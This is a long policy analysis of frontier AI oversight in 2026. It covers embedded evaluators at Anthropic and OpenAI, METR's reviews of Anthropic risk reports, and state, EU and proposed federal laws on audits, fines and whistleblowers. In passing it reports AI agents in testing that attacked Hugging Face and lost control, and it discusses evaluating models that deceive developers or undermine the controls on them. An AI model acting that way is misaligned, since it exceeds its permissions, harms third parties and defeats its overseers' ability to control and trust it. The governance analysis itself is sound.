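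Amodei writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. The postponed training could be the most expensive example. By the end of July, the company's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year. If a late model reduced them by 1 percent, Anthropic would lose about $650 million over a year, more than three times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract.

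There was no immediate sign that shareholders would punish Anthropic for slowing down. The company had sold shares to the public earlier in November at $83, and the price had fallen below that the week before the announcement. On the morning of November 30 it was up about 8 percent, at $98.85, though one morning's trading can have many causes.

The decision is hard to credit to Anthropic's safety framework, because the company had removed the promise of such a pause from it in February. Amodei describes the decision as a voluntary choice to meet a higher standard. Outside pressure had also grown. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were building and that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

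On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on these limits together and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Like most of Amodei's plan, the proposal depends on rivals accepting the same restrictions.

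## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

On September 12, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised such "embedded" evaluators for OpenAI. This arrangement would make the public less dependent on a company's own account of its tests.

Both companies had used outside testers before, and OpenAI lists deception, hacking and long autonomous tasks among the subjects that testers covered for GPT-5. Those testers mostly had access only to the model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can also observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and question employees directly.

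### What a full audit would require

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, defines an audit as work in which a third party, with deep and secure access to non-public information, verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The verification and the evaluation can have different results, since a developer might describe its safeguards truthfully and still have weak ones.

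The proposal covers misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can do damage without going on sale. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face six months later were still in testing.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much auditors have to trust the company. At the first, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. This is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for every frontier developer. The second level requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers risks across the organization. The paper recommends that the leading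 developers reach it soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. At the fourth, auditors would be able to rule out any material deception by the company.

If a developer claims that its new model falls below the danger threshold for biology, a first-level auditor might run its own tests on the copy it receives. A second-level auditor could also read the training records and interview the staff who ran the original tests, and might learn that an earlier test had gone badly. A fourth-level auditor would have to establish that the company had hidden nothing important, such as a more capable version of the model.

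Evaluators' access can include a model's internal workings, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, with higher levels of assurance requiring more access. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Audit findings would lapse when the conditions behind them changed, since an update can make a conclusion misleading within days.

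The paper treats conflicts of interest as a threat to the whole scheme. Besides disclosure rules and waiting periods, it recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors," modeled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. Government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

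Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, all of which now evaluate developers from the inside. They know the practical obstacles better than most people, but their employers would benefit from the demand for audits that the paper is meant to create.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

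A month later, OpenAI signed up four organizations and gave each a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's checks may have missed. Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work.

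| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays | METR has its own funding; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing, devices and workspace |
| What the evaluator can see | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | Selected models, training records and tests, which differ by assessor |
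| Who can redact or delay a report | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Who can end the arrangement | Anthropic, since its commitment is voluntary | The Apollo and Transluce pilots have fixed lengths, and going further needs OpenAI's agreement |
| Can a bad finding stop a release? | Only if Anthropic decides to act on it | Only if OpenAI's managers or its safety committee decide to act on it |

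The last row shows one advantage of OpenAI's scheme. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release. Assessors can also complain to the committee about access without going through management. If the committee halted a release because of an assessor's report, an outsider with no authority of its own would have changed a commercial decision.

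#### Access that is less than an employee's

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access." Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

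Evaluators can learn from Slack messages and chance conversations about documents they wouldn't have known to request. An engineer might mention a failed test in passing, for example. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it, let Apollo publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, which would make OpenAI look bad. The rule protects OpenAI from having a confused or careless remark published as fact, but employees with something to reveal may hesitate if their employer has to approve the conversation.

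OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. On December 4, however, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

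Transluce also accepted a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it cannot warn the public about a model while OpenAI is still deciding whether to release it. Transluce has access to at least one such model, so the committee could learn of a danger without customers or legislators hearing about it.

#### Independence and money

The two companies chose their own evaluators, as did the audited firms in Gujarat, where letting firms choose and pay their auditors produced false reports. But the companies have partly avoided the problems of paying them. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which will pay for risk assessments among other projects. It could therefore leave Anthropic's offices without losing its budget, though it acknowledges that developers give it model access and free usage, and its work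 would be much harder without them.

Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture in September, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened those businesses could hurt its sales. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and narrower rights to publish.

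Personal ties can also compromise an evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center it shares with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

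The objection about authority is correct, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR never intended to claim that it provides meaningful oversight. It is harder to tell whether friendship softens METR's judgments. The laboratory experiments on auditors suggest that people don't notice such bias in themselves, but METR's published reviews of Anthropic contain some severe criticism.

### METR's review of a risk report

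In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. In one section, the company argued that there was a very low risk of this model, or a less capable one, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The danger is that AI could take over scientific work, including building better AI, faster than people can manage the results.

Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it met this threshold.

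METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey was too weak to support the conclusion. The lowest answer was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50 percent. Employees who put the chance at 1 percent and those who put it at 45 percent would have ticked the same box, and a 45 percent chance is not a very low risk. The survey's title and wording also hinted at the expected result. Its stated purpose was to help rule out a higher danger level, and its questions were about abilities "we don't expect to see."

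Five of the 16 employees had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or changed their minds on reflection. Anthropic followed up selectively, which gave people who had overestimated the model a chance to correct themselves but not people who had underestimated it. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it received only summaries of the conversations. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

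METR also found gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without showing that dangerous automation would reach AI research before biology or cybersecurity. It also looked only for full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment and analyzed every result while people only chose the direction of the research.

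METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. If it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

#### What changed, and why

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27 it delivered two versions of the review, one about the report as it stood and one that assumed two corrections. METR expected Anthropic to state that one respondent had not answered the question and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so it dropped one significant criticism and one minor one.

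Both corrections made the report's description of its evidence more accurate but did not strengthen the evidence. In the updated review, METR still objects to the survey's design and to the logic of the argument. It recommends that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording and offer an answer such as "less than 1 percent."

METR had little formal power to obtain more. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, under the terms of this pilot, veto publication, but it did neither. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if no review appeared. That probably gave METR more influence than its contract did, although Anthropic may simply have been willing to fix two plain errors.

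METR finished its report too late to affect the launch of Opus 4.6. The public had been using the model for months, and Anthropic had already announced the more powerful Mythos, which the report did not cover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* instead assessed whole companies and their most capable internal models, on a schedule that didn't depend on releases. The participating companies still decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

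#### More access and more redactions

By the autumn METR had its embedded team, and its findings became more worrying. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's August report and the models the company had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

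METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

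In the spring, METR had seen less and Anthropic had redacted nothing. An evaluator with deeper access is more likely to see trade secrets, and the best evidence about automated AI research is often a description of how to do it. Anthropic's reason for withholding details is plausible for that subject, and publishing them might even have sped up the race. But a company could give the same reason for withholding almost anything embarrassing about its research.

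The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of the hidden material could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on a question where another expert with the same evidence might disagree. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned about this in September. She thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI model might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish the evidence first so that other researchers can develop standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* answers that some details have to stay secret and that outsiders need experts to interpret them. The two positions conflict most over automated AI research, where the evidence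 is both hard to interpret and valuable to rivals.

### Whether publication is enough

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." Those tools include measurement standards, channels for telling the relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, a requirement to fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibility. She points to finance and aviation, where outside assessments have repeatedly fallen short.

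The pilots provide some of the items on this list. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a published standard for how evaluators operate, but no equivalent standard defines a dangerous result. OpenAI's board committee can receive bad news, though it is inside the organization. Neither company has agreed to let an evaluator compel it to fix anything.

The reply to Bogen is that publication can itself be a penalty. A developer may lose customers, employees or political goodwill after a critical report, and it can avoid some of that loss by fixing the problem first. Publication also reaches people with more power than the evaluator. NPR reports that METR's November findings raised concern about how close leading companies were to letting AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field called for new regulation of the practice.

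The size of the penalty depends on what the evaluator may publish and when. In the earlier example, waiting would gain the developer $75 million and lose it $300 million, for a net loss of $225 million. Suppose that releasing a model despite a public warning would cost it $500 million in lost business (an invented figure). If the warning is certain to come out before the launch, the company waits. If redactions and delays leave only a 30 percent chance that the public will learn of the danger, the expected cost of releasing falls to $150 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the company releases the model.

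Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence." Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were also considering having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

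This is weaker evidence for the reply than it first appears. The companies said they worried that trade secrets would reach rivals, and they would have wanted control for that reason even if bad safety findings did them no harm. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the two kinds of information can overlap, which makes the motives hard to separate. Apollo's contract addresses this by barring OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, but OpenAI can still withhold confidential evidence behind that finding.

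None of these evaluators has yet publicly concluded that a particular model is too dangerous to release. In the spring, METR criticized the evidence for a conclusion it accepted, and in November it still judged the risk from the July models to be low. Anthropic announced its pause on releases 25 days after METR's November reports, but the company was by then under pressure from several sources, so the timing is weak evidence of METR's influence.

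An evaluator that disagreed with a launch could also resign publicly. A threat to resign would be more credible from a group like METR, which has other funding, than from a contractor that depends on the developer's fees. But an evaluator that resigned would lose its access, and the developer could replace it with a more accommodating one unless the law limited its choice of evaluators.

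## Laws, bills and industry bodies that attach consequences to safety findings

A developer's internal evaluators can find a danger, but only the developer can decide to act on it. A law could change that, but how much depends on who writes the safety standard, who picks and pays the auditor, who sees the result, what the penalties are for violations, and who can issue a corrective order, which is a legally binding instruction from a public authority to fix a deficiency or withhold a model. So far, American laws have mostly let more people see the results.

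### Laws already passed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first American law written specifically for frontier AI. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much third parties were involved. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

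SB 53 makes the promises in a developer's safety framework legally binding but lets the developer write them. The framework has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds and internal governance, but the law doesn't set the thresholds. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text therefore appears to let a company relax a rule and release a model before publishing the change or the reason for it.

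Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so the loss of control alone would probably not have required a report. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and might have applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI this way.

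New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). As amended, it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law closely modeled on the RAISE Act and California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York and Illinois both require incident reports within 72 hours. Only Illinois requires independent audits, which start in 2028 and check whether a developer complies with the law.

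Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. It generally calls for outside evaluators but makes exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified one. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but it must still comply with the act.

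| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Who writes the standard | The developer | The developer, subject to regulators' rules | The developer | The EU, with details in the code |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | No audit required | No audit required | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules | The developer, under the code; the European Commission can also appoint experts |
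| Who sees the result | The public sees summaries; the state sees incident reports | Much the same | Much the same, plus a published audit report | Mainly the Commission |
| Power over a release | No approval needed | No approval needed | No approval needed | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

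People often defend letting developers write the standard by arguing that fixed rules age quickly. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. For example, a law that named Anthropic's autonomy tests would have become much less useful once Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew most of them. But legislators can let a regulator update the rules. New York did so, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), while California's officials can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

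California also considered much tougher rules in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required yearly independent audits and allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power, rising to 30 percent for later violations (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). An early version of SB 53 also included audits, starting in 2030 to give auditing firms time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists cuts to the bill, including a drop in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 kept most of its publishing requirements but lost or weakened the provisions most likely to cost developers money.

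### Fines compared with sales

By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, a yearly rate of $26.8 billion. Dividing a fine by a company's yearly revenue and multiplying by 525,600, the number of minutes in a year, gives the fine's equivalent in minutes of sales.

| Penalty | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
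| $1 million once (California) | 8 minutes of sales | 20 minutes of sales |
| $3 million once (repeat violation in New York or Illinois) | 24 minutes of sales | 59 minutes of sales |
| $1 million a day for a year (proposed federal law) | 0.56 percent of yearly sales | 1.4 percent of yearly sales |
| 3 percent of yearly revenue (European Union) | $1.95 billion | $804 million |

In the earlier example, the developer waits only if a penalty adds at least $225 million to the expected cost of releasing. A $1 million fine adds less than half a percent of that amount, even if the developer is certain to pay it. The maximum European fine would be enough for a company of Anthropic's size if the company put its chance of paying at 12 percent or more.

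These figures leave out some of the consequences of breaking the law. A lawsuit by a state attorney general can force a company to hand over embarrassing documents, and customers may not want to buy from a company that a court has found in violation. Prosecutors can also allege several violations at once. But fines this small can't deter much by themselves, and they matter least to the biggest companies. For a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, $1 million is about 17.5 hours of revenue.

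The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how the California law might work in practice. If the state sued OpenAI for breaking its own framework and won on a single violation, the fine would equal at most about 20 minutes of the company's sales. OpenAI would have a decent chance of winning, because it wrote the ambiguous rule and can argue about what the rule meant.

Fining companies for breaking their promises also discourages them from making promises. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell legislators and regulators. The risk of fines may be why Anthropic's framework for California is thinner. A legal minimum for what a framework must contain would limit this effect, because a company could no longer reduce that risk by promising very little.

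### Employees who report a danger

Fines don't deter violations that nobody outside the company discovers, and employees are often the first to know about them. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to deal with it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), people who use it are entitled to monthly updates on the investigation. Employees who face retaliation can sue, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

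California's whistleblower protections for AI employees have large gaps. Legislators removed contractors from the protections, although developers often bring in outsiders as red teamers. The law doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may safely tell, so it would not have covered the testers who complained to the *Financial Times* about OpenAI's shortened tests. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so a worry that a model flatters vulnerable users would rarely qualify. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credits the law with giving employees a secure channel and making companies tell them their rights.

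New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois goes further than California by requiring developers to give officers and directors a summary of internal reports every quarter. That could help a board like OpenAI's in 2023, which depended on executives for information it didn't trust. An employee who doubts that management will pass on a warning would know that the directors are due to hear of it within three months.

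### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a federal bill on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and increase a developer's duties with its size:

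- **Every frontier developer** publishes a safety report with each new model and reports critical incidents within 72 hours. Losing control of a model counts even if nobody gets hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified.
- **A large developer**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also follow a published framework that meets federal minimum requirements. Each year it hires an auditor to check that it does.
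- **A very large developer**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to audit AI developers.

An IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, while the yearly auditor would only check whether the company follows its own rules. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the company could not withhold or soften bad findings before the government saw them. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion of the plan. The developer would have to forward that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the original report. The Under Secretary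 could review the redactions if officials thought they went too far. Evaluators of Anthropic and OpenAI have no such way to appeal redactions.

The developer would still choose and pay both the auditor and the IVO, as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would bar auditors' fees from depending on their findings, bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and require an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry. These rules are sensible, but an auditor would still have a reason to please a client who could hire someone else the next year.

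#### What counts as safe enough

An IVO would have to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test includes all the harm to the public, whereas a profit-seeking developer considers only the share it would bear itself. The test is therefore a much better standard than the developer's interests, but an IVO applying it could still approve a model whose release should be delayed.

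In the earlier example, releasing now carries a 2 percent chance of a $50 billion harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the model would bring $5 billion in benefits (an invented figure), it passes easily. Yet three more months of work would prevent $750 million of expected harm at a cost of $300 million. A better rule would also cover whether the developer had taken every precaution worth its cost. The Under Secretary could perhaps add this by regulation, since the bill lets that office set the minimum requirements for assessments.

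#### Who could make a developer act

The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to respond or misrepresenting what the company has done, but it does not list ignoring a recommendation as a violation. A developer that fails to follow its own framework would face the same daily fines, and regulations could make some fixes mandatory. Otherwise, if an IVO reported that a developer's security was too weak and the developer did nothing, the main pressure on it would be that the government and the public knew about the problem.

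The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop building, releasing or using a model if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning one that is present or impending. An IVO that found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a first order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful disobedience would be a crime.

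Over 45 days, those fines could reach $450 million, while Anthropic would sell about $8 billion in services. An executive would probably worry more about prosecution than about the fines. This is the strongest power in the bill, but it depends on officials' willingness to call a catastrophe imminent. Many of the cases that trouble safety teams involve a serious weakness or an ambiguous test result and fall well short of an emergency.

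In November, Trahan proposed revisions on the July text's two biggest weaknesses, government assignment of evaluators and corrective orders. Having the government assign evaluators would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Ordinary corrective orders would let officials act on a deficiency before it became an emergency. The Gujarat results suggest doing both, since honest reports there improved plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was willing to punish the plants.

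Anthropic's Amodei went further in June, calling for the government to have the power to block releases. At present, the US government can only ask companies to cooperate. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes an order from that month asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. A company that expects its rivals to refuse has a strong reason to refuse too. A mandatory review would remove that reason, but only for companies the law can reach.

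#### Where the bills stand

In August, Kelley reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a House committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. On November 19, two Democrats and a Republican outlined a separate plan, the SAFE AI Act. One of them, Sara Jacobs, complained that "the companies write their own rules" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline included required safety frameworks, outside checks, fines and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but its sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

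A bipartisan bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks in October.

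The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats made large gains in the November elections, and WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight of AI companies next year. That oversight may not lead to legislation, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes.

### A market for private regulators

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In their scheme, the government sets a target outcome, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private companies to achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these private regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the target, and the government checks their results and can withdraw their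 licenses.

Supporters see this as a way to deal with rules that quickly become outdated. In Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, Andrew Freedman, head of the policy group Fathom, argues that "freezing them in place won't work" and that competing verifiers can adapt. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says the necessary tests don't exist yet. It argues that a licensed industry would attract money and talent to the problem, which a few small groups such as METR now work on with whatever access they can negotiate.

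The lack of good tests is also an objection to the plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its audits and risk evaluations depend on methods that nobody has developed. A government that can't measure risk also can't tell which private regulators are doing a good job. If developers choose their regulator, competition may favor the most lenient one, as it seems to have done among bond-rating agencies once bond issuers became their customers.

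The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out. This resembles the refundable payment that Bova et al. found more effective than a bounty, because a verifier would lose its business for missing a danger but keep it if it worked carefully and found nothing wrong. The bill would shield IVOs from most lawsuits, so losing the license would be the main penalty for carelessness.

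Like that payment, the threat is weaker for a danger that might stay hidden for years. The government might also hesitate to revoke a license if there were only two or three licensed IVOs, because developers could be left without a verifier. The duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for clients, so a shortage could delay the whole scheme. The bill calls for a yearly report to Congress on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

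### Conflicts between state and federal rules

The differences between state AI laws look manageable so far, though AI companies often object that they can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the three state laws overlap so much that they amount to a national standard. Where they differ, a developer can usually follow the strictest, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

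The harder question is whether a federal law should replace the state ones. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it blocked so many state laws. The sponsors narrowed that provision in the FRONTIER Act, which would still override state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but not general laws or laws protecting children. Bullock then called it the best AI safety bill "ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," though he still saw flaws.

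Replacing the state laws with the FRONTIER Act would not necessarily weaken developers' incentives. A developer that ignored its framework for 90 days could owe up to $90 million under the Act, compared with $1 million in California if the state treated it as a single violation. The timing is a bigger concern, because if the bill became law on January 1, 2027, developers would not need a framework until January 2028, and the first IVO assessments would come later. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

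Many advocacy groups want the federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. A September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urges the Senate to preserve states' right to do so, and to let the government set binding standards and require independent audits. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want states to keep this right. Letting states add requirements would preserve protections that a federal law might omit. For example, the FRONTIER Act's published summary includes no whistleblower rules, and it isn't clear whether California's would remain in force.

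The future of state laws is uncertain even without a new federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes that the administration might challenge the three laws under an executive order targeting state AI rules. A developer deciding how much to spend on compliance might reasonably wait to see which rules survive.

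### Whether rules protect the largest companies

Regulation can hurt competition if small companies struggle to afford it. Suppose audits, lawyers and reports cost every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure). That is 0.03 percent of Anthropic's sales but 4 percent of sales at a company that sells $500 million a year. An established developer might therefore support strict rules partly because they burden smaller rivals more, as David Sacks and other critics suspect.

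The American laws address this objection by exempting smaller companies from their most expensive requirements. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no model of its own to audit. The laws also exempt most academic researchers, who can't afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The rules therefore apply mainly to the handful of frontier developers, the companies that critics accuse of wanting them.

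The exemptions, however, could also apply to a new laboratory that raises $5 billion, trains one of the world's most capable models and has no customers. Because it has no revenue, it would avoid SB 53's duty to publish a framework and fall outside the FRONTIER Act's two upper tiers, although the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. A test based on spending or capabilities alone would cover such a laboratory.

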